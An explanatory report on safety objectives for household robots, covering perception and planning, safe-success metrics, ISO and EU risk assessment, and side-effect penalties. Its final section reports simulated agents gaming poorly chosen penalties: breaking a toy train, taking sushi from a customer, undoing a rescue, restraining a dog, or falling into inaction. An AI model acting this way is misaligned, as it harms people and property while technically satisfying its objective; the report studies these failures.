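# Objectives for household robots facing unmodelled objects, pets and people

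## What a household robot is told, and what it is left to work out

A household robot is a machine that moves about a private home and does physical work there, such as cleaning floors, fetching things or clearing a table. People give it a task objective, which is what they ask or train it to achieve, expressed as a reward, a goal or a spoken instruction. They also hold it to safety requirements, which are outcomes it must avoid whatever the task, such as spilling a hot drink on someone. Both are usually short. "Tidy the living room" leaves out the hamster, the half-finished jigsaw and the extension lead under the rug, and no designer could list everything like this in advance. Much of the work in home robotics therefore concerns what the robot should do about things its designers never modelled.

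### The machines

Robot vacuums and lawn mowers are the simplest machines this report covers. They drive over a floor or a lawn and have no arms, so they can bump into, run over, drag or cut things, but cannot pick them up.

Wheeled robots with arms can handle household objects. Shen and Du (2026) reported in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* that GigaAI's SeeLight S1 prepared and served a breakfast of bread and microwaved chicken in less than eight minutes in a model apartment in Wuhan. An arm gives a robot many more ways to cause harm, because it can drop or spill anything within its reach, or hand it to a child.

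Humanoids are shaped roughly like people, usually with legs. According to The Robot Report, 1X's humanoid NEO will at first open doors, fetch items and turn off lights; for other chores, the owner can book a remote operator, who watches through the robot's sensors and can guide or control it. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics rents out humanoid cleaners for $30 an hour in a pilot open to 1,000 households, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. One customer thought the robot did a solid job, but De La Cruz (2026), in *Present-Day Developments*, noted that a human operator was still controlling it remotely. By late 2026, floor robots are ordinary appliances, while home robots with arms have reached only trials, paid pilots and pre-orders, with people still controlling some of them remotely.

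### From a request to a movement

Suppose someone on the sofa says "bring me the tea". A robot has to do several jobs to turn those words into arm movements. Older robots divide the jobs among separate programs, while newer ones partly merge them into a single neural network. Both kinds of robot still have to do every job, and different information is available for each.

Perception turns camera images, depth readings and joint positions into an estimate of the scene, such as a mug on the counter, a person on the sofa and a low table between them. This estimate lacks some information that matters for safety. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that a hot glass can look almost identical to a cold one. The robot can grasp and carry either equally well, but it has too little information to do so safely.

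Planning breaks the request into steps: drive to the kitchen, grasp the mug, carry it, hand it over. Large models trained on text and images now often do this job. One of them, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans tasks lasting several minutes, while separate models control the robot's body (Google DeepMind, 2026). Such a planner has a lot of general knowledge, including that tea is usually hot, but it is slow, and its only information about this particular mug comes from the cameras.

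The movement policy turns each step into motion. In many recent robots it is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write such a policy as a conditional probability:

π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, l)

Here aₜ is the action at time t, o₁ to oₜ are the observations so far (images, and in some systems the positions of the robot's own joints), and l is the instruction. Most of these models learn by imitation. People steer a robot through a chore many times, and training adjusts the network to make the actions they chose as probable as possible, given what the robot's sensors recorded at that moment. The training formula has no term for harm. If the demonstrators carried mugs slowly, the network will probably do the same, but if none of them carried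 a full mug with a cat underfoot, training hasn't determined what the robot will do in that situation.

Many policies also produce actions in batches, which makes motion smoother but delays reactions. If a robot executes 50 actions a second and must finish each batch of 25 before changing course, its arm may not react for half a second to a cat that jumps onto the table just after a batch begins.

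Motor control runs fastest. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid in which a slow system interprets the scene and puts behaviours in order, a second sets targets for all the joints 200 times a second, and a third handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. Motor control works with angles, forces and torques, which are nearly the same for a full mug and a small brick of the same weight.

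Finally, the safety layer is hardware or software that can override the task software to block, change or stop a movement. It might cap the arm's speed near a person or trigger a protective stop, which the robot's own safety functions impose to avoid harm. Such layers work well for quantities a designer can specify in advance. Tsai and colleagues observe that most of them are designed on the assumption that the relevant hazards are already known, whereas keeping a person safe may depend on the combination of distance, force, temperature and what the robot is holding.

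For a robot to act on the wish not to scald anyone, somebody has to turn that wish into a rule, a penalty or a learned habit, the robot has to apply it to current evidence, and the permitted movement has to happen as predicted. The rule may cover people but not the dog. The robot's picture of the room may be two seconds old, or the floor may be more slippery than the controller's model assumes. Tsai and colleagues conclude that a passed safety check is valid only for one version of the rule and one set of observations at one moment. Their position paper relies on thought experiments, but this point follows from how the machines work and needs no trial to support it.

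### Why a home is harder than a factory

Most robots in use today are industrial machines that repeat a single job. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts their number at about 5 million. Factory engineers can fit the surroundings to the robot. They fence off the cell, deliver each part to the same spot, train the staff and set the power to cut out when somebody opens the gate.

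A living room can't be arranged around a robot the way a factory can. The clutter changes between breakfast and lunch, and a dog may fall asleep on floor that was clear an hour earlier. Visitors may not know that the house has a robot, and a toddler may try to climb its arm. Instructions are also less orderly than in a factory. For example, a guest may ask the robot to fetch something from a room that the owner has closed to it. ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, therefore covers domestic animals and property as well as people. It uses the term "safety-related object" for an animal or possession that the robot must be kept from harming.

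To show how reliable a household robot must be, Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Behind a factory fence, most of those mistakes would only spoil a part. In a kitchen, any of them may happen next to a child, with no trained person nearby. Some danger remains after every precaution, and engineers call this the residual risk. In a home, it falls partly on people who never chose to have the robot.

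### Five kinds of unfamiliar situation

An unfamiliar situation involves something that the robot's designers did not model and its training did not cover. This may be an object, but it may also be a being, a combination or a history.

- A new object. A visitor leaves a portable oxygen machine beside the armchair, and nothing like it appeared in the training data.
- A known object in a new state. The robot has carried this mug a hundred times, always half full, and today it is full to the brim and scalding.
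- A new relation between known objects. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, the robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The arm can keep well clear of the pitcher and still drag it to the floor.
- A being that acts on its own. A cat walks under the robot's wheels, or a child reaches up for the mug.
- A history the robot did not see, or did not keep. The same paper has a robot wipe up paint with a dark cloth and get interrupted while rinsing it. Later someone asks it to wipe a pale chair. The cloth lies folded, and its appearance gives no clue whether paint remains.

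A strange object may look strange, so a robot that measures its own confidence has some chance of flagging it. In the lamp example, by contrast, every object is recognisable and an ordinary collision check finds nothing wrong. The cloth is harder still, because a better camera pointed at the folded fabric would not help. The robot would need a reliable record or a fresh inspection. In the cat example, an estimate that was correct when the robot planned its path is wrong by the time it drives. Real situations also mix these cases, as when a child hands the robot a toy that has just been in the dog's mouth.

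Engineers address these problems in three ways. Specification means writing down the task objective and the safety requirements, including a way to count side effects, which are changes the robot causes in the home that its task did not call for. Handling uncertainty means that the robot detects when its information is inadequate and tries to improve it. For example, a robot unsure whether a lamp's cord is free could look from another angle or ask the owner. A fallback is what the robot does when it cannot or should not continue. It may stop, slow down, set down its load, retreat or ask a person.

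A careful fallback is no use to a robot that never detects the need for it, and a robot can detect a threat to the pitcher only if its specification makes the pitcher matter. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) starts with the fallback. Its subtitle says robot failures are inevitable, so it proposes a simulated test bench that injects faults into household scenes and measures how bad the consequences are.

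### Finishing the task and avoiding harm

A robot can do its chores well and still be unsafe. The tea task therefore has four possible outcomes, since the robot may succeed or fail and may do either safely or unsafely.

| | No safety requirement broken | A safety requirement broken |
|---|---|---|
| Tea delivered | Safe success: the mug arrives and nothing else in the room has changed | Unsafe success: the mug arrives, after the arm has swung it over a baby's head |
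| Tea not delivered | Safe failure: the robot puts the mug back on the counter and reports that it could not get past the dog | Unsafe failure: the robot drops the mug on the dog |

Ordinary testing misses runs that complete the task unsafely. *SafeCasa* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined a trained policy in a simulated kitchen and found that its unsafe runs mostly involved drops and collisions. Some of these runs still counted as successes. For example, if the gripper opens too early but the object happens to land inside the target area, a test that checks only the object's final position records a success.

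For each run, S is 1 if the robot achieves the task and 0 otherwise, and V is 1 if it violates a safety condition and 0 otherwise. *SafeStage* (2026) defines the safe success rate as the average of S(1 − V) and the unsafe success rate as the average of S·V. The two add up to the success rate that developers usually publish.

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) replayed runs from existing simulated tests and checked them against safety limits, such as those on contact force, tilt and slipping. Across nine policies in a simulated kitchen, between 38% and 56% of the successful runs broke at least one limit. The limits are strict. Pushing a bystander object more than 5 millimetres breaks one, as does tilting a carried object more than 15 degrees, so the percentages are very different from injury rates. However, the simulated scenes contained no people, so the tests left out much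 of what makes a home dangerous.

Competence does help. *SafeManip* (2026) reports another set of simulated tests, in which failed runs broke safety rules about 1.7 to 7 times as often as successful ones each time a rule applied. But the rate among successful runs never fell to zero. Tsai and colleagues agree that better perception and control help robots both complete tasks and stay safe, but they argue that even as robots improve, the two goals will differ whenever a robot reaches the limit of what it can do. A robot that cannot deliver a hot drink may still be able to steady it and put it down away from people. This is safe noncompletion, which means leaving a task unfinished with the robot, its load and the surroundings in a stable, harmless state. It is a stricter standard than the "safe failure" box, because a robot that freezes with a full mug held out over the sofa has left the drink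 in an unstable position without having broken any rule yet.

Safety figures alone mislead in the opposite direction, since a robot that never leaves its charger commits no safety violations. *SafeStage* warns that a policy can earn a low violation rate by rarely acting, or by failing before it reaches the dangerous part of the task. Safety is also harder to measure than task success. One look at the end shows whether the mug has arrived, but checking that nothing went wrong means watching the whole run. Kim and colleagues asked AI models to judge from camera images whether a policy's runs were safe. The best model, after special training, was right 74.7% of the time, compared with the 66.7% it would have scored by calling every run safe.

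## Listing who and what the robot could harm: risk assessment and the standards

A test can record a violation only if somebody has already decided what counts as one. SafeVLA-Bench, for example, can't record a burned child, because its scenes contain no people. A company that builds a household robot has to decide what counts as a violation across a whole home, and it has to decide early, because the task objective, the safety layer and the tests all depend on the answer.

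Engineers make this decision through risk assessment. ISO 12100, an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for all kinds of machinery, sets out the general procedure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, legally requires manufacturers to follow the same steps.

### From limits to warnings

The manufacturer begins by defining the limits of the machine: what it is for, who will be near it, and where and for how long it will work. This is fairly easy for a factory press but much harder for a robot sold to "help around the house", because every advertised chore widens the limits. The assessment has to cover scalds if the robot may carry drinks, and knife injuries if it may load the dishwasher.

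The limits also include reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Regulation defines as use that the instructions do not intend but that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". Examples are a child sitting on the robot's base, or somebody hanging a shopping bag from its arm or giving it an overfilled mug. The maker can't just forbid such use in the manual, because the Regulation requires a design that prevents abnormal use wherever it would create a risk.

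Next, the assessors list the hazards, which are potential sources of harm, and the situations in which somebody could be exposed to them. Hot tea is a hazard wherever it is, and it creates a hazardous situation when the mug is above a baby.

They then estimate each risk from the severity of the possible injury and its probability. ISO 12100 breaks the probability into how much time people spend exposed to the hazard, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether the person could avoid or limit the harm. The last factor matters a lot in a home, because a baby can't step back from a slow arm the way an adult usually can.

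Neither ISO 12100 nor the Regulation prescribes a formula for combining these estimates. Some companies score severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. This gives a rare fatal accident (5 × 1) the same score as a frequent bruise (1 × 5), so the assessors still have to read each row, not just its score. They evaluate each risk, which means deciding whether it is low enough to accept. If it isn't, they reduce it and repeat the steps, because a protective measure can create a new hazard.

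The manufacturer has to reduce risks in a fixed order. Inherently safe design comes first, which means removing the hazard or changing the machine itself to reduce it. Protective measures, such as guards, sensors and automatic stops, deal with what design cannot remove. Only then may the manufacturer rely on information, by telling users about the residual risk and any training they need. Letting the tea cool would remove the scald hazard, but few people would buy a robot that serves lukewarm tea. A lid on the mug is the next best design measure, a speed limit near people is a protective measure, and a warning label is information. It makes sense for the label to come last, since the person most at risk may be too young to read it.

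### Hot tea, a dog, a child and a visitor

Suppose a robot carries a full mug of hot tea from the kitchen to the sofa. On the way it passes a dog asleep on the rug, a ten-month-old baby crawling and a visitor who walks with a cane. The intended use is carrying drinks to adults on one floor of a home. Foreseeable misuse includes filling the mug to the brim, leaving off the lid and leaving the child alone with the robot. The ratings below are illustrative, and another assessor could defend different ones.

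| | Sleeping dog | Crawling child | Visitor with a cane |
|---|---|---|---|
| How harm could happen | A wheel runs over a paw, or the dog wakes, jumps up and knocks the mug | The child pulls at the robot or its load and tea lands on the child's head and chest; a wheel traps fingers | The robot clips the cane or blocks the path, and the visitor falls |
| Severity | Moderate to high: crushed paw, scald | Very high: a deep scald can scar for life | Very high: a fall can break a hip |
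| Likelihood without measures | Medium: dogs sleep where robots drive | Medium: babies crawl towards moving things | Low to medium: visits are rare, but a visitor may not expect a robot |
| Chance of avoiding harm | None while asleep | Almost none | Limited: the visitor cannot step aside quickly |
| Safer design | Covered wheels, light base | Locking lid, mug held out of reach, no gaps that trap fingers | No parts that stick out at cane height |
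| Protective measures | Wide detour, or wait if there is no room | No hot drinks while a child is on the floor; protective stop if one comes close | Give way early and keep clear of the cane as well as the legs |
| Information | Advise owners to keep the dog's bed off the robot's routes | Warn adults never to leave the child alone with the robot | Sound and light while moving; ask owners to tell visitors |
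| Residual risk | A dog under a blanket that the sensors miss | A child who crawls out from behind the sofa after the robot sets off | Sensors that take the cane for a chair leg |

The lid is probably the most useful entry in the table because it makes a spill less likely in all three columns and works even when the cameras fail. The rule against hot drinks near a child on the floor is stricter, but it only works if the robot detects the child.

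The columns also treat the dog, the child and the visitor one at a time, whereas the robot meets them together. If it makes a wide detour around the dog, it may drive into the visitor's path. If the child triggers a protective stop, the sudden braking may spill tea from a mug without a lid. This is why assessors repeat the procedure, but they can't cover every combination. A living room with 20 people, animals and objects contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so assessors have to group the combinations by how the harm happens.

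### What ISO 13482 adds

ISO 12100 applies to lathes as well as robots, so it has nothing specific about dogs or tea. ISO also publishes standards for particular kinds of machine, which take precedence where they differ from ISO 12100. The one for home robots is *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (ISO 13482:2014). It covers mobile servant robots, which fetch and carry, as well as robots that physically support a person's movements and robots that people ride on. It doesn't cover toys, medical devices, industrial robots, or anything that flies or travels faster than 20 km/h.

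The standard deals mainly with harm to people. It also covers safety-related objects where appropriate, provided that the owner has installed and maintained the robot properly and uses it as intended or in ways the maker could reasonably foresee. The sleeping dog and the laptop on the coffee table therefore belong in the assessment. But "where appropriate" gives the maker considerable discretion, so a company could reasonably include the dog and leave out the goldfish.

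Many of the hazards that ISO lists could apply to any appliance, such as batteries, stored energy, noise and static electricity. Others arise because the robot moves by itself. People may not notice it, or it may lose track of where it is. One clause concerns incorrect autonomous decisions and actions. BSI's *Robots at your service*, a guide from the United Kingdom's national standards body, explains that makers should reduce the chance of a wrong decision and limit the risk of injury if the robot makes one anyway. It gives the example of a robot that people ride, which should check that its passenger is properly seated before moving.

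On the tea run, the robot might wrongly classify the child as a large toy and drive on. Better recognition makes that mistake less likely. If recognition still fails, for whatever reason, the lid and a low speed reduce the injury. The second part of the requirement is therefore especially valuable in unfamiliar situations, where the maker doesn't know in advance which decision will go wrong.

ISO notes in the 2014 edition that no exhaustive, internationally recognised pain or injury limits for collisions existed when it was published. A maker therefore could not look up how hard a robot may bump into a toddler. ISO says later editions might contain fuller figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women.

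### The second edition

ISO is preparing a second edition to replace the 2014 text. ISO still listed it as a final draft in the approval phase in June 2026 and apparently had not published it by early December, so the 2014 text remains current.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft circulated for comment late that year, shows the main changes, although the final text may differ. The new title reflects a wider scope, which covers robots for professional as well as personal services. The draft removes the clauses on robots that carry people, adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts, and gives wearable robots a long chapter of their own.

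The draft's scope is "limited primarily to human safety" and no longer includes the sentence that extended it to domestic animals and property. Makers may still choose to protect them, and many measures that protect a child's fingers will also protect a dog's paw. But if the final version keeps this wording, makers will no longer have an explicit reason in the scope to put the dog in the table. They will still have one in European law, because the Machinery Regulation protects people and, "where appropriate", domestic animals and property.

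ISO has also started on a standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, covering requirements that industrial and service robots share. It was a working draft in April 2026, so it is unlikely to help anyone designing a home robot now.

### Appliance standards and UL 3300

Robot vacuums and mowers mostly follow different rules. The 2024 draft excludes cleaning robots and lawn mowers already covered by International Electrotechnical Commission standards, chiefly IEC 60335, a family of safety standards for household appliances. IEC 60335 has a general part on matters such as electric shock and overheating, and further parts with tests for particular products. A pass-or-fail test is much easier to write for a machine with one job, because the people writing it know where a mower's blades are and what they are supposed to cut.

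In the United States and Canada, UL 3300 covers consumer and commercial robots for service, communication, information, education and entertainment. It adds electrical, fire and mechanical requirements that a test laboratory can certify. A home robot with arms needs to meet these requirements, but certifying its battery and wiring does not show whether it should carry tea past a baby.

### What European law will require of learned safety functions

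ISO standards are voluntary, but the EU's Machinery Regulation is binding and will replace an older directive from 20 January 2027. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published in August by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, confirms that the EU's recent changes to its AI rules did not alter this date.

Under the Regulation, a safety function is one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. A neural network that detects people and triggers the protective stop performs a safety function. A vision-language-action model that only moves the mug probably does not, as long as something else keeps people safe. This distinction matters because, according to a summary by the European Parliament, an outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, as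 well as machines with such systems built in.

The Regulation also sets requirements for self-evolving systems. The maker's risk assessment must cover hazards it can foresee from the system's intended changes over the product's life. The robot must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". Its software must be able to record the decisions behind its safety functions, and the maker must keep those data for a year. People must be able to correct the robot at any time, and neither the robot nor its operators may change settings in ways that could lead to danger, even while it is learning.

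Some of the older-style requirements are just as relevant to carrying the tea. Nothing the machine holds may fall, and a power cut or lost network connection must not create a hazardous situation. A robot that loses its Wi-Fi while carrying a mug across the living room must therefore keep hold of the mug.

How far these rules apply in the home is uncertain. The Regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". If the term covers any behaviour learned from data, most modern person detectors need an outside assessment. If it covers only systems that keep learning after sale, a maker can avoid the assessment by freezing the network before the robot leaves the factory. The requirement to stay within a "defined task" is also hard to apply to a robot bought to take almost any instruction, since a maker could define the task as "household assistance", which rules out very little.

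The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they already fall under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment, but it doesn't define "household appliance" either. The maker of a Wi-Fi-connected robot that does the dishes could argue that the robot is a household appliance and so is excluded. The European version of the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 contains an annex that relates its clauses to the Regulation, so the standards bodies seem to expect the Regulation to cover at least some home robots. A regulator or a court may eventually have to decide which robots are excluded.

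The AI Act, a separate law, was going to apply its requirements for high-risk AI to safety components in machinery, but EU legislators have postponed them. According to EUROGIP, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moves those requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to the gap on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation, arguing that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's obligations, such as those on data governance and bias.

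They have a strong point about training data. A person detector trained mostly on standing adults may miss a crawling baby, and requiring makers to examine the training data would be a direct way to find that out. But when they claim more broadly that the Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations, they underplay its requirements on logging, correction and self-evolving behaviour, which will apply from January 2027 anyway. Makers also can't wait for the missing rules. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises that until harmonised standards appear, manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, take the state of science and technology into account.

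### Should a standard set limits and tests?

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in South Korea, thinks the revision of ISO 13482 avoids the hardest problem it needs to address. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that people and robots continually change each other's behaviour. For example, a visitor with a cane might stop to let the robot pass, but the robot treats a stationary person as an obstacle and turns, so the visitor has to react again. The visitor could fall even if each movement is within safe limits.

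Lee accepts that ISO 13482 and its guidance recognise hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions, but objects that the standard has no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for hazards that arise between a person and a robot. Somebody also has to decide whose way of walking counts as normal and how much risk is acceptable. Lee points out that older adults, often the main intended users, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard.

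This would be too strong as a claim about the whole standard. The 2024 draft has a subclause on verification and validation for most of its general hazards, including autonomous decisions and people's awareness of the robot. It also has a binding annex on how well safety functions must perform and an optional method for evaluating braking distance. Lee's narrower point still holds, because a robot can brake within the required distance and still cause the visitor to fall by confusing them.

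The introduction to ISO 13482 contains the case for a standard built around a process. ISO reasons that the hazards depend on the type of robot, its purpose and how people install and operate it. The same hazard can also carry a different level of risk from one robot to the next, so protective measures may vary, and a risk assessment determines what each robot needs. Lee's description of the home supports this argument, because if homes and people vary so much, a test with one standard corridor and one standard visitor would cover very little of that variety, and a maker could tune the robot to pass it.

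ISO can't fine anybody, so Lee's complaint about enforcement applies to governments. BSI notes that ignoring its version of the standard breaks no law, although a court could use it as a benchmark of good practice after a serious incident. In the EU, once the authorities have formally adopted and cited the standard, a product that follows it is presumed to conform to the legal requirements the standard covers, according to the European edition of ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014).

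Lee's argument is stronger on limits and tests, though. Without common numbers, two companies can assess the same tea run, reach opposite conclusions and both claim to have followed the standard. Differences in risk between robots also don't explain every gap. ISO gave no collision limits in 2014 because there were no agreed data, and the 2024 draft still requires makers to consider whether the figures in two older standards suit elderly people and children. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with fewer on standards, which lag behind the technology.

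Standards could sensibly set limits for quantities that matter in every home, such as speed and contact force, as soon as researchers have the data. For behaviour, a standard could require trials with people who differ in age, mobility and familiarity with robots, and leave the maker to assess the rest.

### Hazards that nobody foresaw

A risk assessment depends on what the manufacturer can foresee, and both the standard and the law reflect this. ISO 13482:2014 covers conditions that manufacturers can reasonably foresee. The Machinery Regulation's detailed requirements apply to hazards under the conditions the manufacturer foresees or in "foreseeable abnormal situations", but its general design principles, including the order of protective measures, always apply.

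A list can cover many unforeseen scenes if its entries describe ways of causing harm. An assessor is unlikely to predict that a lamp's cord will catch around a glass pitcher, but could reasonably list "the robot pulls on something attached to the object it is holding", which also covers a tablecloth or a dog's lead. There are far fewer ways to injure someone, such as crushing, cutting or burning, than there are ways to arrange a living room.

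The risks on such a list are hard to estimate. The entry "The robot knocks over a household object" would cover the visitor's portable oxygen machine, and an assessor would probably rate the severity as the cost of a repair. But if the visitor depends on the machine, the same bump could be fatal without the robot touching anyone. Likelihood can be just as hard to estimate. Before robots have done housework in many homes, nobody can know how often one will pick up a folded cloth with no record of what it last wiped. And even a perfect entry in the maker's files doesn't help the camera see the cord.

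Another reason to put inherently safe design first is that it works without the robot having to recognise what is in front of it. A locking lid, a low top speed and a light arm give some protection even to a hamster that nobody listed in the risk assessment, whereas a rule about children protects only the children the robot detects. These limits also make the robot less useful, because an arm too weak to hurt anyone may also be too weak to lift a full laundry basket.

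Gentle hardware also cannot prevent harm that the robot causes by choosing the wrong action. A slow, weak arm can still hand a toddler a button battery or lay a tea towel on a hot stove.

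## Writing a task objective that still counts what nobody listed

A robot that plans its actions picks the one that scores best on its task objective. If that objective covers only the chore, the robot gives no weight to anything else in the home.

### The vase in the way

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example. A cleaning robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the rest no weight, so the robot may do a lot of damage for a tiny gain in its task.

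Suppose a household robot earns 10 points for fetching a cup and loses 1 point for every second it takes. The direct path takes 4 seconds and breaks a vase, so it scores 10 − 4 = 6. The path around the vase takes 6 seconds and scores 10 − 6 = 4. The robot therefore breaks the vase to save two seconds. If the designer subtracts a penalty p for a broken vase, the direct path scores 6 − p, and the robot goes around if p is greater than 2.

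The penalty determines how long a detour the robot will accept to avoid breaking the vase. With p = 3, it will accept up to three extra seconds, but if the only way around adds four seconds, it will break the vase. This limit also depends on the rest of the objective. If the designer later decides that the robot is too slow and subtracts 2 points per second, the path that breaks the vase scores 2 and the detour scores −2 before any penalty, so a penalty of 3 is no longer enough to protect the vase.

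This works for vases because somebody thought of them. Amodei and colleagues ask what happens when there are many kinds of "vase", such as an electrical socket the robot could short out or a wall it could damage. Researchers have proposed several ways to make an objective cover them all.

### Forbidding harm outright

One option is a hard constraint. The robot maximises its expected task reward, but only among plans whose expected number of violations stays at or below a limit d:

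maximise E[task reward] subject to E[violations] ≤ d

If d is zero, no amount of reward can justify a violation. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) argues for something similar, warning that when rewards have no upper bound, a large enough reward can always outweigh a penalty. Its agent therefore estimates future violations and future reward separately. It first narrows its choice to the actions with the best violation estimate, then picks the one with the highest estimated reward.

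This strict ranking suits a few terrible outcomes, but it can stop a robot from doing anything. Almost any movement in a home carries some tiny chance of harm, so staying on the charger will usually have the lowest estimated violation. A designer can allow a small tolerance, but must then decide how much risk to accept for a cup of tea, which again means weighing harm against usefulness.

Somebody also has to write the constraints, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, describes listing them all as labour-intensive and brittle. A single general constraint would be shorter but tends to forbid too much. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that must never do anything that makes its starting state unreachable. The robot can't make an omelette, even if its owner wants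 one, because breaking an egg can't be undone.

It seems sensible to use constraints for safety requirements, such as never pouring hot tea on anyone, and penalties for the many lesser side effects.

### Measuring how much the robot has changed

A general side-effect penalty doesn't mention vases. Krakovna and colleagues write the robot's total reward at each step as:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

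Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, where a state is a complete description of the room and the robot. The term s′ is a comparison state, d measures how far the actual state has departed from it, and β sets how heavily that departure counts. A good choice of β lets the robot break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward is large, but not break a vase to save two seconds.

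The simplest measure is whether the robot could still return to the comparison state. But any irreversible action then incurs the maximum penalty, so a robot that has broken one of a hundred vases has no reason to avoid breaking the rest.

Relative reachability fixes this by counting all the states that the robot can no longer reach:

d = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(R(s′; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, and R(x; y) is how easily the robot can get from state x to state y, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a room has two vases, each intact or broken, and ten places where the robot can stand, there are 40 states. While both vases are intact, the robot can reach all 40. If it breaks one, it can no longer reach 20 of them, so the penalty is 20/40 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach 30 of them, so the penalty is 30/40 = 0.75.

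The example also shows a weakness in the formula, because the second vase adds only half as much penalty as the first, and a third would add half as much as the second. The formula also gives an eaten biscuit the same weight as a broken heirloom, since each removes half of the reachable states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others and learning the weights from people, but that requires some of the work the general penalty was meant to avoid.

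Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the robot a set of extra goals that it never pursues. The penalty is the change in how well it could pursue them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the robot could expect on extra goal i after taking action a, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the extra goals are arranging flowers in the vase, rolling a ball across the floor and reaching the window. If the robot does nothing, it could score 8, 6 and 6 on them, a total of 20. If it breaks the vase, it could score 0, 4 and 6, because there is no vase for the flowers and the shards get in the ball's way. The changes add up to 10, and dividing by 20 gives 0.5. In the cup example, the robot would go around the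 vase once λ is greater than 4, assuming the detour itself changes nothing.

The extra goals can work even if they are poor guesses about what people want. Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects in their tests. They attribute this to overlap between goals: a broken vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and a mess interferes with many goals that don't mention messes.

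Both methods depend on the strength of the penalty, λ. In experiments by Turner and colleagues, where the task was worth 1 point, no agent reached its goal once λ exceeded 1. They suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which is safer than starting low and raising it after an accident. *RLVP* (2026) calls the extreme case an "inaction trap". In its tests, training with a penalty and no task reward cut task success to zero in every run.

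### Compared with what?

A penalty for change also needs a baseline to measure the change against, and a poorly chosen baseline can make the robot behave worse than it would with no penalty.

The obvious baseline is the room as it was when the robot started, but this penalises the robot for changes it didn't cause. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for every metre between the dog and the place where it was lying, and 1 point for every second the robot spends. The dog gets up to walk 3 metres to its bowl. If the robot can keep the dog in place by holding it for two seconds, it loses 2 points instead of 3. The objective therefore rewards the robot for restraining the dog, which nobody asked it to do.

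Simulated agents have done much the same. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), a robot had to cross a room where a toy train ran around a track. The robot was penalized for any departure from the starting state, so it immediately broke the train to keep it in place. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant in which an agent only had to walk to a goal. When the penalty compared the room with its starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt before a hungry customer could eat it. This happened with both the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties.

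Another comparison point is the room as it would now be if the robot had never moved. The dog would have gone to its bowl anyway, so its walk adds no penalty. However, this comparison gives the robot a reason to undo its own good work. For example, it might earn reward for catching a glass that the cat has pushed off a shelf. Without the robot, the glass would have smashed, so an intact glass counts as a departure and keeps adding to the penalty. After collecting the reward, the robot can stop the penalty from growing by dropping the glass. In both research groups' tests, agents similarly rescued a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back.

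Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, a comparison called "stepwise inaction". The robot is penalized once for catching the glass and gains nothing by dropping it later. Because an action can cause damage later, as when a glass placed on a sloping shelf slides off, the robot simulates two futures, one in which it puts the glass down and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start.

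Doing nothing isn't always harmless either. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot carrying a heavy box is hardly passive if it suddenly stops. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which would crash if the driver did nothing at any point. If the car's actions were judged against that crash, spilling coffee in the car would not be penalised. Similarly, if a robot halfway through pouring tea did nothing, the cup would overflow. The robot needs a more sensible default, such as "finish pouring and put the pot down", but a designer would have to write a different one for each activity.

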